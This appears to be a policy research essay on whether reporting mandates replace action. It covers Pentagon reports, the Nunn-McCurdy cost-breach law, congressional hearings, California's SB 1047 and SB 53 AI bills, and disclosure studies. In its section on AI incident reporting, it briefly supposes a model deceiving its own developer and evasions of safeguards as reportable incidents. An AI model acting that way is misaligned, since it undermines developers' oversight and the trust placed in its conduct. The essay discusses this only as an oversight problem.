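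The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 set nearly all of the periodic reports on an official January 1993 list to end after four years unless Congress acted to keep them, so agencies did not have to justify ending each one. Congress restored reports in at least 13 laws between 1999 and 2008. One of these laws kept every report required by any law relating to the federal budget, because the committee responsible thought it impractical to pick them out of the list.

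Many reports seem to have ended permanently, though nobody has established how many, or how many were still being written when the act passed. The act may have mostly removed reports that agencies had already stopped writing. It also caused at least one accidental gap, when a reporting requirement expired before Congress restored it.

Congress applied the same method to Pentagon reports in the NDAA for fiscal 2016, which set the reports required by earlier NDAAs to end after two years. A year later it extended a selected group until December 2021. The Section 809 Panel counted 29 acquisition reports that ended by November 2017. One was a quarterly report on the littoral combat ship's mission modules. POGO later used those modules as an example of what SARs reveal. Whether ending the quarterly report was a loss depends on how much it added to the SARs, which continued.

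The panel then reviewed 28 acquisition reports that were due to expire in 2021 and recommended repealing most of them. One was a plan for the Pentagon's weapon test ranges, due every two years. The panel considered it redundant because the Pentagon's chief weapons tester covered much of the same ground in an annual report. The centre that wrote the plan objected that the two overlapped only slightly and that its plan took a broader view. The centre was not a neutral judge of its own report, and a committee would have to read both documents to know who was right. But the objection does show that at least some authors believe their reports are useful.

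The Section 809 Panel also wanted reporting requirements to expire automatically. Under its draft law, any new requirement for a periodic Pentagon report would lapse after five years if it had no end date, unless Congress had expressly exempted it. Existing reports would get end dates too, and each February the Pentagon would send Congress a list of the requirements due to expire that year. The panel admitted that a later Congress could undo an expiry date.

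The proposal would have had little effect on the total because it covered only periodic reports required by law. Kenney and Smith's figures show that no more than 105 of the 1,145 new requirements for fiscal 2019 were periodic. One-off requests, which account for most of the growth, already end by themselves. Kenney and Smith preferred a shared catalogue of all active reports, which committees and the Pentagon could review regularly, and thought this would make expiry dates unnecessary. A catalogue would help committees avoid ordering the same report twice, but it would not require them to drop any. An expiry date would at least make Congress decide whether to renew a report, though the budget exemption of the late 1990s suggests that Congress may renew everything at once.

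Members of Congress still disagree about whether they order too many reports. In July, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the House and Senate versions of the latest defence bill. The House version would have eliminated roughly 40 reporting requirements, while the Senate version contained many new ones.

### Reports that never arrive

Ebright is certain that the Pentagon fails to send some of the reports it owes, but she told Federal News Network that the extent of the problem was unknown and that the Brennan Center had requested the data under freedom of information law. The Pentagon has to publish some of the missing reports, so outside groups can see that they are missing. Defence bills are further evidence, because they sometimes withhold money until the Pentagon sends a report that Congress ordered up to five years earlier.

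The Pentagon's own records are not enough to establish whether reports reach Congress on time. About two-thirds of its active reporting requirements are triggered by events and have no fixed due date. GAO also heard that the tracking system could show a report as late when Congress had received it on time, because the legislative affairs office did not close an entry until it had a copy of the covering letter.

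Webert, Reynolds and Anderson (2018), in *Tracking Down the NDAA Reports*, asked committee staff about 13 reports that had fallen due under the latest NDAA and learned that the administration had submitted four. Congress was debating some of the subjects that the missing reports were meant to cover. But the count was taken too early to distinguish late reports from those that would never be submitted. The strategy for Syria, for example, was only a little over six weeks late, and Webert and colleagues accepted that complex subjects and vacant posts could explain some of the delay.

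A clearer case is a report on the use of military force that was due every 180 days from June 2020. According to Just Security's *Analyzing Previously Undisclosed Use of Force Reports*, the first Trump administration filed neither of the two reports that fell due before it left office. In another case, the administration released an annual report on its war powers only after the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued. Protect Democracy's *In Face of Lawsuit, President Trump Releases Report on War Powers Authority* credits the lawsuit, though the group has an interest in claiming that its suit worked.

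These examples come from organisations that follow war powers and human rights, so they are weak evidence about routine reports on, for example, military housing. But they suggest that administrations are most likely to withhold reports on contested subjects, which are the ones Congress most needs. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Unchecked and Uncooperative* describes how combat involving US troops in Niger made legislators wonder what else they had not heard about. Congress concluded that its existing reports on hostilities were not working and ordered more, and the executive branch delayed or failed to submit some of those as well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider complain of this cycle, in which lawmakers respond to failed requirements by adding new ones.

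The broadest check is *Who is complying with the CMRA?*, a July 2026 audit of the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, the 2022 law that created GovInfo's public repository of reports. The audit compared the 1,057 reports in the repository with the 3,297 requirements in the Clerk of the House's official list of what agencies owe Congress. Matching by legal citation found at least one deposited report for 92 requirements. The auditors then had a language model propose matches for each deposited report, and checked its suggestions against citations, wording and agency names. This second method found at least one report for 266 requirements, or about 8%.

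An agency can send a report to a committee without depositing it, so the audit does not show that agencies ignored the other 92% of their reporting duties. The repository has taken deposits only since October 2023, and the act exempts some reports. Even on the narrowest reading of the law, though, the auditors found that most requirements with a plausible duty to deposit had nothing in the repository. The matching was also imperfect. The safest conclusion is that the public still cannot see most of the reports Congress orders, which weakens POGO's argument that outsiders can raise the alarm when a committee does not.

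More than a third of the deposited reports did not match any entry on the Clerk's list. The auditors will have missed some matches, but 68 of these reports cite a law that appears nowhere on the list. Congress therefore does not have a complete record of the reports it has ordered, and an overseer without one will often fail to notice that a report is missing.

If Congress notices that a report hasn't arrived and cares enough, it can withhold money. Ebright describes provisions that let the Pentagon spend only half of a travel budget, or three-quarters of an operations budget, until it delivers a particular report. The Senate's version of the latest defence bill would similarly limit travel funds until the secretary of defense reports on how the Pentagon buys software. Limiting travel is a clever penalty because it inconveniences senior officials without damaging the armed forces. Congress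 could hardly carry out a threat to withhold a quarter of the operations budget, so officials may not take it seriously.

These provisions also show the Pentagon which reports Congress most wants. Kenney and Smith complained that congressional staff often said some reports mattered more than others but didn't say which. They asked for guidance because Pentagon staff hesitate to rank the requests themselves, and the House Armed Services Committee had told the department in 2011 that deciding what was valuable to Congress was not the department's job. But Congress can threaten funding over only a few reports at a time, and a report that arrives years late can't inform decisions made before it arrived.

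### Who reads them

No one measures whether members of Congress or their staff read the reports they receive. Kenney and Smith reprinted remarks that two members made to the Washington Post in 2014. Senator Mark Warner compared unread reports to the lost ark in the first Indiana Jones film, which ends up in a government warehouse, and Representative Mike Quigley said that an incoming report was "stored in the abyss". The Pentagon had an obvious reason to choose those quotations, because the document argued that Congress should change its practices.

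The people who deal with the reports give a more mixed account. The GAO director responsible for the 2022 audit told Federal News Network that many of the defence committee staff she met said they relied on some of the reports. Ebright says reports typically go to committee staff, who may summarise one for a member known to be interested, often because that member sponsored the requirement. She also accepts that many reports go unread and thinks Congress should be more selective about what it asks for.

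Members may therefore learn what a report contains while reading very little, provided an aide has read it. Aides' attention is scarce, and the Pentagon has used it poorly. Until recently, most reports arrived on paper, and committee staff told GAO that they had no easy way to find old ones. The Pentagon attributed this to a law on how reports are delivered, but Ebright says that law plainly requires electronic copies. During the pandemic, the Pentagon began sending more reports electronically than on paper.

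Of the three views of reporting, the one that depends on reports being read therefore has partial support. Staff read and value some reports, so it is wrong to say that nobody looks at them. But a required report may still go unread, and whether it is read probably depends on whether someone in Congress still cares about the subject.

### How more reports can tell an overseer less

An unread report wastes its author's time, and a large number of reports can also hide the important ones. Economists have studied this problem most closely in banking. Banks have to monitor their customers' transactions and send the authorities a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. These reports are event-triggered, but the bank has to judge whether the event has occurred. It faces a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but loses little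 by reporting an innocent customer.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents a formal model of how fines for failing to report suspicious transactions affect what a bank reports. The bank knows more than the authorities about how suspicious each transaction is, and the authorities use its reports to decide what to investigate. If the fine is moderate, the bank reports its most suspicious transactions. As the fine rises, the bank also reports less suspicious ones to be safe. The authorities receive more reports, but each is a weaker sign of crime, so they learn less about where to look.

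As an invented example, suppose that filing a report costs a bank $100 and that all laundering eventually comes to light. The bank will report a transaction if the chance that it is laundering, multiplied by the fine, is more than $100. It has 100 transactions with a 50% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance, and 100,000 with a 0.1% chance. The police can investigate 100 reports and cannot tell which ones the bank finds most suspicious.

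| Fine for a missed case | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases police find in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1,100 | 100 | About 9 |
| $1 million | 101,100 | 200 | Usually none |

With the largest fine, the reports include every laundering case, but the police find almost none of them because the reports no longer reflect the bank's judgement about which transactions matter. If the bank reported every transaction, its reports would not help the police choose which ones to investigate.

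The result depends on the police being unable to sort the reports. If the bank had to rank them, or the police had good software to do so, the extra reports would do much less harm. Takáts found the empirical evidence consistent with the model, but later research from Italy complicates this. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in filings at banks the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

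Both findings can be right. Pressure on a bank that has been neglecting its duty will bring in useful information, because the bank still has obvious cases to report. Once a bank reports those cases, it can respond to more pressure only with weaker ones. Inspectors can also examine how a bank chooses what to report, whereas fines for missed cases don't address that choice.

An agency that receives reports from a handful of AI developers is in a very different position from the police in this example. If six companies each sent a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models, the agency would receive 24 documents a year. One official could read them all, so their number would not explain why any went unread in California. Whether Cal OES has the capacity to judge their content is a separate question. With so few companies, the agency should also notice when one misses a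 deadline, and it can telephone to ask why.

The "crying wolf" problem could still arise inside a single document. A company that fears being accused later of hiding a risk has reason to mention every risk it can think of, in similar language and at similar length. An official who reads about 80 possible dangers and can't tell which two worry the company's own researchers is in a similar position to the police with 101,100 reports. Asking each developer to rank its risks, and to begin with whatever has changed since the last summary, would preserve the developer's judgement of which risks matter most, which is what the agency most needs.

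Incident reports are more likely than periodic reports to become too numerous, because nothing limits how many are filed. The number of periodic reports depends only on how many developers there are and how often they must report. California defines an incident narrowly and its fines are low relative to the developers' size, so for now developers have little reason to over-report. That could change if a state responded to a scandal by making every evasion of a safeguard reportable and raising the fines. A company whose chatbot holds millions of conversations a day might then file thousands of reports, which could make a serious one, such as a report of a model deceiving its own developer, harder to find.

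## Whether reports lead overseers to act

A committee can read every report it receives and still leave the hard decision to somebody else. Testing whether overseers order reports as a substitute for deciding therefore requires looking at what they did once they had the information. The Nunn-McCurdy law is a good first case because it specifies the figure that should prompt a decision and sets a deadline for making it.

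### How the Nunn-McCurdy law works

Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy sponsored the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which Congress passed in 1982 after large cost overruns on weapons such as the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* quotes McCurdy's reasoning that officials would fear a bad reaction from the White House budget office, Congress or the public, and would have to ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower, who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was less hopeful, and in the debate on an earlier version he compared the reports to closing a gate after the horse had gone.

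The law uses the two measures of unit cost that appear in a SAR and compares each with two baselines. The original baseline is the estimate from before a programme enters development, and the Pentagon can revise it only after a critical breach. The current baseline is the most recent approved estimate, which the Pentagon can revise at certain points, such as the start of full-rate production. A programme is in breach if either measure of unit cost crosses any of these limits:

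| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Suppose an aircraft programme starts development with an estimated unit cost of $100 million, and both measures grow at the same rate. When the estimate reaches $122 million, the programme has a significant breach. At the start of full-rate production, the Pentagon resets the current baseline to $122 million. The estimate then rises to $139 million, which is only 14% above the current baseline but 39% above the original, so the programme has another significant breach. At $151 million, the estimate is 24% above the current baseline and 51% above the original, so the breach is critical.

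Until 2006 the law defined breaches only against the current baseline. Under that rule, the Pentagon would have had no breach to report at $139 million and only a significant one at $151 million. In the SARs for 2005, the first to reflect the change, 13 of the 17 breaches were against the original baseline, according to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011).

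A programme manager sends a unit cost report to the military department's acquisition chief every quarter, and immediately if there is reason to suspect a breach. If the acquisition chief confirms a breach, Congress must receive a notice within 45 days of the quarter's end, or of the manager's report if that came mid-quarter. The notice includes the reasons for the increase, the Pentagon's response and the names of the people responsible for controlling costs. After a significant breach, the law requires only this notice and a Selected Acquisition Report (SAR).

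A critical breach obliges the Pentagon to find the root cause and to estimate what the programme would cost unchanged, what it would cost with looser requirements, and what the alternatives would cost. The secretary of defense must then end the programme or, within 60 days of the SAR, certify to Congress that:

- the programme is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military need
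- the new cost estimates are reasonable
- the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it
- its managers can control further growth

In 2009 Congress made termination the default for programmes that breach the critical cost growth threshold, partly because members worried that programmes with chronic cost growth kept continuing. Under the rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, a programme that is not terminated loses its most recent milestone approval, and the Pentagon must restructure it to address the cause of the growth. Until the programme receives a new approval, signing contracts for it requires special permission.

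The default is weaker than it looks, because the secretary who must justify the programme runs the department that wants the weapon. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment must find the new estimates reasonable. This is a useful check on the military department, but the director works for the secretary. Congress doesn't vote on the certification, though it can cut the programme's funding, as it could without the law.

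Congress may also hear too late to do much. In 1983, certification had to come within 97 days of the end of the quarter in which the breach occurred. By 2016 it could take 195 days, or 225 if the breach wasn't reported until the annual Selected Acquisition Report. The Congressional Research Service found that 20 of the 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015 came during production, when the Pentagon had already spent much of the development money. Pentagon officials say some of the delay is justified because an early warning may be wrong and managers need time to cut costs before anyone declares a breach.

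### How many programmes it has ended

From 1997 to 2009, 47 of the Pentagon's 134 major programmes had a total of 74 breaches, 39 of them critical. Eighteen of the 47 breached more than once, including a missile-warning satellite programme with four breaches and the F-35 fighter with three. GAO found only two programmes that failed to win certification after a critical breach, and the Pentagon cancelled both, a Navy missile defence system in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008. The Pentagon also ended at least five other programmes that had breached, but GAO could not tell whether the breaches were the reason.

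The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015, some of which also appear in GAO's count. It names three programs that were cancelled after a critical breach: the reconnaissance helicopter, a presidential helicopter and a set of radios for Army vehicles. On that count, about one critical breach in eight led to cancellation. Only two of the cancellations came after Congress made termination the default, so the new rule did not make cancellation the usual result.

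### The Sentinel missile

The largest recent test case is Sentinel, the nuclear missile the Air Force is developing to replace its Minuteman III. Its unit cost crossed the critical threshold in January 2024. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified that the programme should continue and put its total cost at about $141 billion, 81% more than the September 2020 estimate.

Two years later the programme was still restructuring. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO wrote that it would remain unclear whether the cost and schedule estimates from the 2024 review were reliable until the programme had final estimates and a new approval for development. Engineers were still designing the launch silos and control centres. Only four of the 15 critical technologies were mature, and the programme had written about 18% of its software. The missile, which the Air Force considers the most mature part, had shown problems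 in ground tests that might require design changes. Officials planned to restart full development in December 2026 and to field the missile in the early 2030s.

To save the Sentinel program, the Pentagon had to certify in 2024 that its new cost estimates were reasonable. GAO's doubts don't prove that they were unreasonable, since a reasonable estimate can still turn out wrong. But the certification gave Congress much less assurance about the price than the word "certify" suggests.

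The breach did lead to changes. The programme had planned to make its first test flight from a silo. It now plans to launch the first five flights from a pad above ground, starting in 2027, to learn about the missile sooner, and to attempt a silo launch in 2030. The Pentagon has also put a new manager in charge, and the programme is building a full-scale prototype of the silo. A count of cancellations would not include these changes. It is too early to say whether any of them will save money.

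### A formality or a deterrent

Critics think the Nunn-McCurdy Act has become a formality. POGO (2026) calls it poorly enforced, and a fact sheet, *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, objects that the secretary can save a programme no matter how large its overruns or how long its delays. The ground control system for the newest GPS satellites (OCX) supports their case. It had a critical breach in 2016 but was certified to continue. In late 2025, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

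But a programme that survives a breach may deserve to continue. The Small Diameter Bomb breached after the Pentagon cut its order from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to use fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the programme had to spread its fixed costs over fewer bombs, so its programme acquisition unit cost rose by 17%. Cancelling the programme over that rise would have made no sense, because the bombs themselves had become cheaper. The NDAA for fiscal 2012 let programmes keep their milestone approval after a critical breach if a deliberate change in quantity was the main cause.

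If the law works as a deterrent, most of its effect comes before a breach, so counting cancellations can't measure it. Managers do seem to try to avoid breaches. The military's Joint Staff set up a "trip wire" to examine cost growth before it reached the legal limits. The manager of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z attack helicopter reportedly said the programme had cut a planned purchase from 105 to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". This example is less encouraging, because avoiding the report also kept Congress from learning about the cost growth.

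Nunn-McCurdy breaches have become less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. Deterrence could explain the decline, but so could tighter budgets, fewer new programmes, better cost estimates and the earlier cancellation of some of the worst performers. The service's 2016 report found that few analysts credited the law.

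The number of breaches is also a poor measure of cost growth, because it depends on the rules. It jumped when Congress added the original baseline, although the programmes had not become more expensive. It also rose in 2001 and 2009, when new administrations sent no annual SARs. In 2001, the administration also decided to fund several programmes at higher independent estimates. A better test would compare actual cost growth in similar programmes before and after 1982 or 2009, allowing for changes in the defence budget. Even that test would have few programmes for comparison, because the law applied to nearly every major programme at once. The Missile Defense Agency's programmes did not report breaches, but they would make a poor comparison group, since in 2010 GAO was still urging the agency to set cost baselines.

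The deterrence argument is plausible but unproven. There is stronger evidence that a critical breach makes the Pentagon re-examine a programme and often restructure it, which an ordinary SAR does not do. For Congress, the law has come closer to replacing action, because members wrote a rule that appears to require cancellation but lets the secretary keep the programme.

POGO supports a bill, H.R. 4372, under which Congress would have to reauthorise a programme after its second critical breach. The bill would also shorten the reporting deadlines and count the cost of keeping weapons in service, which the law currently leaves out even though it can be two-thirds or more of a system's lifetime cost. According to POGO, the fiscal 2027 NDAA that the House passed in July includes two of these three changes, while the Senate committee's version includes none. As of September, the two chambers had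 not settled their differences.

Congress has narrowed the law's reach. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 raised the spending thresholds that define a major programme, so fewer programmes will face the strictest rules, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes. The thresholds rose from $525 million for development or about $3.1 billion for procurement, in fiscal 2020 dollars, to $1 billion or $4.5 billion, in fiscal 2024 dollars. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Programmes on the faster "middle tier" route are exempt whatever they cost. Breaches may therefore become rarer even if the Pentagon gets no better at controlling costs.

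### What hearings achieve

Most reports have no threshold attached. When Congress responds to a bad one, it usually calls officials to a hearing. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, tried to measure whether these hearings work. They studied improper payments, which are payments an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, such as unemployment benefits paid to a fraudulent claimant. Both parties want fewer of them, and the share of an agency's payments that are improper can be compared across agencies and years. Since 2002, the law has required agencies to estimate and report that share for their riskier programmes.

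Ban and Hill matched these estimates with congressional hearings on improper payments from fiscal 2000 to 2021. They compared changes at agencies whose officials had testified with changes at other agencies, controlling for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected all of them in a given year. After a hearing, improper payment rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and about 0.17 points for individual programmes.

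A cut of 0.2 percentage points in the improper payment rate is small relative to the problem. A federal highway programme made $697 million of improper payments in 2021, out of $49 billion. Such a cut would reduce that by $99 million, leaving almost $600 million. Across the government, the average improper payment rate for programmes that had to measure it rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite five laws and dozens of hearings.

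Ban and Hill's main finding is a small reduction, but their data can't rule out either no effect or a fairly useful one. When they looked for a single lasting drop after a hearing instead of a gradual decline, they found one of 1.5 points, about a quarter of the 2021 average. But agencies had their hearings at different times, so the main method partly compares newly questioned agencies with ones that earlier hearings may have already changed. A method that removes those comparisons gave imprecise results and no sign of a substantial effect.

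Other forms of pressure did no better. Members rarely wrote to agencies about payments, which were the subject of only 80 of 34,419 recorded contacts with 11 agencies. Complaints in House Appropriations Committee reports had small and uncertain effects. The average rate fell from about 5% in 2009 to 3.75% in 2013, after an executive order, new guidance from the White House budget office and a new statute. It later rose again, and no similar fall followed the measures of 2013 and 2014. These comparisons are weaker than the one for hearings because the orders and statutes applied to every agency at the same time.

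The budget office's guidance contains a clear example of reporting in place of action. If a high-priority programme missed its targets for reducing improper payments two years in a row, it had to send the office's director a report.

Ban and Hill also checked whether changes in the reported rates predicted which agencies Congress would call to testify, and found that they did not. They wanted to make sure that Congress had not picked agencies that were already getting worse, which would have biased their results. The finding is also relevant here because, if committees had been using the annual figures to choose whom to question, an agency whose rate had just risen should have been more likely to get a hearing. The test may have missed a weak relationship, and committees may have responded to an agency's size or to a scandal. Still, Congress had more than a decade of comparable figures on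 a problem that everyone wanted to solve, and there is little sign that it used them to decide which agencies to question.

### Weapon programmes after half a century of reports

Congress has received regular reports on major weapons since 1969, and the results are still poor. GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 programmes with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Among the 72 major programmes with comparable data, costs rose in a year for 46, by a total of $122 billion, and fell for 16, by $47 billion. The average time from starting a major programme to delivering a first usable capability had risen to just over 12 years.

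GAO expects this average to rise further. The average excludes six programmes that have not yet set new delivery dates, most of them because of long delays. Eight others have postponed tests or production decisions without moving the delivery date, which leaves less time for the remaining work.

Three programme offices told GAO that their programmes had been terminated or were likely to be: the M-10 Booker combat vehicle, OCX, and the Constellation frigate, which the Navy has cut from 20 ships to two. The programmes had been in development for between five and 13 years. GAO attributes all three decisions to long delays and development problems, and in each case the decision or recommendation came from within the Pentagon. Congress sometimes keeps funding troubled programmes. For fiscal 2026, the president requested no money for a new Army helicopter engine whose contractor expected cost overruns,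 but Congress provided $175 million.

That was a decision, and Congress may have had good reasons for it. So rising costs don't prove that Congress failed to act on what it read.

GAO's figures cannot show what would have happened without the reports, because every major programme has had to report and there is no comparison group. Comparisons over time are also difficult, since the mix of programmes changes from year to year and today's weapons contain far more software than those of 1969. Costs might have grown even faster without reporting. But the figures do show that regular information is not enough to keep weapon programmes on time and on budget.

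Since 2022, GAO has recommended that the Pentagon develop weapons in short cycles and test early versions with users. The Pentagon agreed with many of these recommendations but has not fully carried them out. Some reforms in the NDAA for fiscal 2026 resemble GAO's proposals, so its reports may have helped shape the law, though others wanted similar reforms.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In AI, the clearest possible case of reporting replacing action is California's move from a bill that imposed a duty of care to a law that mainly requires disclosure. The bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill and the later law both required safety documents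 and protected whistleblowers, but differed in what they required a developer to do about a danger it had found.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such requirement |
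| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been $20 million, 20 times the maximum under SB 53. The difference in what they require of developers matters more. SB 1047 would have let the state argue in court that a developer's precautions were inadequate. Under SB 53, the state can argue that a developer broke its own framework or misled the public, but a developer that honestly describes weak precautions and follows them has probably complied.

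When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models and does not account for where they are used, so his objection to SB 1047's scope was probably not decisive. He seems to have accepted the new bill because it removed the duty of care and the liability that came with it.

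Supporters of SB 53 reply that only a disclosure bill could have become law. This is largely right for the legislature, which had already passed the stronger bill, SB 1047, and almost never overrides a veto. But Governor Newsom could have signed SB 1047. He vetoed it, commissioned a study and then signed SB 53, substituting disclosure for the duty that SB 1047 would have imposed. That may not have been a mistake, since he may have been right that the duty was badly designed.

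Similarly, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The governors of the first two states to act thus both preferred disclosure to a safety duty, which supports the claim that nothing stronger could have passed. Their choices also show how a reporting bill can make it easier to drop a stronger one, since each governor could still sign an AI safety law.

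The claim that nothing stronger could have passed is weakest for outside audits, which Illinois has enacted.

Supporters also argue that disclosure helps lawmakers write better rules later. SB 53 partly provides for this. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the act's main definitions, and Cal OES must begin its annual summaries of incidents. But those summaries need not cover developers' confidential reports on internal use, and the first law to go further, in Illinois, came before either process had produced anything. Its drafters could have learned from the frameworks companies had published, but not from California's incident data. Political pressure may strengthen AI laws sooner than evidence from reporting does.

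Nunn-McCurdy is a precedent for strengthening a reporting law. Congress passed it mainly to learn about cost overruns, then saw the Pentagon avoid breaches by resetting baselines. It closed that gap 24 years after passing the law and made termination the default three years later. The amendments show that an overseer can learn from a reporting law and tighten it, but that this can take decades even with a common unit of cost and dozens of breaches to learn from, neither of which California has for AI.

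## Whether reporting changes what the reporting organisation does

A reporting law can be useful even if no overseer acts on the reports, if having to report makes organisations behave better. This effect is hard to study in weapon programmes, which have no comparison group, and in AI developers, because the AI laws are too recent. The best evidence comes from mines, water suppliers, factories and hospitals, where some organisations were legally required to report more than others.

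Most of the studies compare changes at organisations that have a new reporting duty with changes at similar ones that don't. Suppose violations fall by 20% in the first group and by 8% in the second. Something that affected both groups, such as better equipment, probably explains the 8%, so researchers credit the duty with the other 12 percentage points. This method is convincing only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the duty.

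### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about the financial industry. The section required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, to include their mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual financial reports. Most also had to file a notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

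The federal mine inspectorate had already been publishing the records on its website since 2000, typically within a day of an inspection. But the site ranked below 54,000th in traffic among American websites, and anyone who wanted a company's overall record had to assemble it mine by mine.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 registered companies with mines with unregistered owners. Citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% in the registered companies' mines, relative to the others. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

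This is good evidence against paper compliance. Government inspectors issue the citations, so a company could not reduce them just by writing a better report. The number of minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, did not rise, so inspectors do not seem to have become more lenient by replacing serious citations with minor ones. The lost output also suggests that the mines were working differently.

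Investors seem to have been part of the reason. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.41% when it filed an imminent-danger notice, a loss of about $4 million for the shareholders of a $1 billion company. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger than when a citation appeared only on the inspectorate's website.

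The main weakness is that the law followed a disaster, so registered companies may have faced more public anger than private ones and might have improved without a reporting duty. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends since 2000 and responded alike to a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. This makes public anger a less likely explanation, though the 2006 accidents killed 14 people, about half as many as Upper Big Branch.

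### Water suppliers' reports to their customers

In 1996 Congress required every community water supplier in the United States to give its customers an annual report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide a copy on request. Larger ones had to publish the report, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online.

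*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail their reports to customers reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project puts the fall in severe health violations at 40% to 57%. Sending the reports directly to customers appeared to have caused these reductions.

A newer study with national data also found that violations fell, but it casts doubt on that explanation. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) used records from more than 46,000 suppliers between 1990 and 2001. Health-related violations fell by about 33% and stayed lower for at least the first four years. Most of this reduction seems to have come from making a report available to customers on request. Mailing or posting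 the reports may have had some extra effect, but this result was not consistent across different versions of the analysis.

It is not obvious why. Fear of losing customers is an unlikely explanation, because almost every supplier is a local monopoly, and even if households had drunk only bottled water, suppliers would have lost only about 3% of household demand. Political pressure is also unlikely, since the effect did not vary with customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues think suppliers most likely learned something from compiling the reports and improved their processes, but had no data on those processes to test this.

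Every community supplier had to report in some form from 1998, so the study behind the 33% figure could compare suppliers that had stronger duties with those that had weaker ones, but could not compare either group with suppliers that had none. The overall fall is relative to earlier years, so other parts of the 1996 law may have caused some of it.

The data have problems too. GAO estimated in 2011 that states correctly passed on only 76% of health-related violations to the national database. Earlier research had also found that suppliers can choose their water samples in ways that avoid detecting a violation, but checking for this nationally would have meant collecting paper files on each of the 46,000 suppliers. Extra disinfectant kills more microbes but leaves more by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could also have reduced the violations that worry customers most by increasing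 others. Baker and colleagues were able to test for this and found no sign of it.

### Plans to prevent pollution

Some laws require companies to plan as well as report. In the 1980s residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and campaigners seemed likely to win a ban on many chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how industry negotiated a milder law, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, to avoid the ban. The Act makes companies analyse their use of toxic chemicals, write a plan to reduce it, and report on their planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the company does not have to follow it or meet any target.

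This is a clear case of legislators substituting paperwork for a stronger measure they could have adopted, as Congress does. The requirement also seems to invite compliance only on paper, because a company could pay for an excellent plan and never use it.

On average, planning requirements do not seem to have replaced action. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares plants in the 14 states that adopted planning laws in the 1990s with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 factories. Plants under the laws had larger falls in the quantity of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to engage in source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards.

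States chose whether to pass planning laws, which weakens the comparison. A state where voters cared enough about pollution to demand a law may also have had tougher inspectors, or companies that expected stricter rules later.

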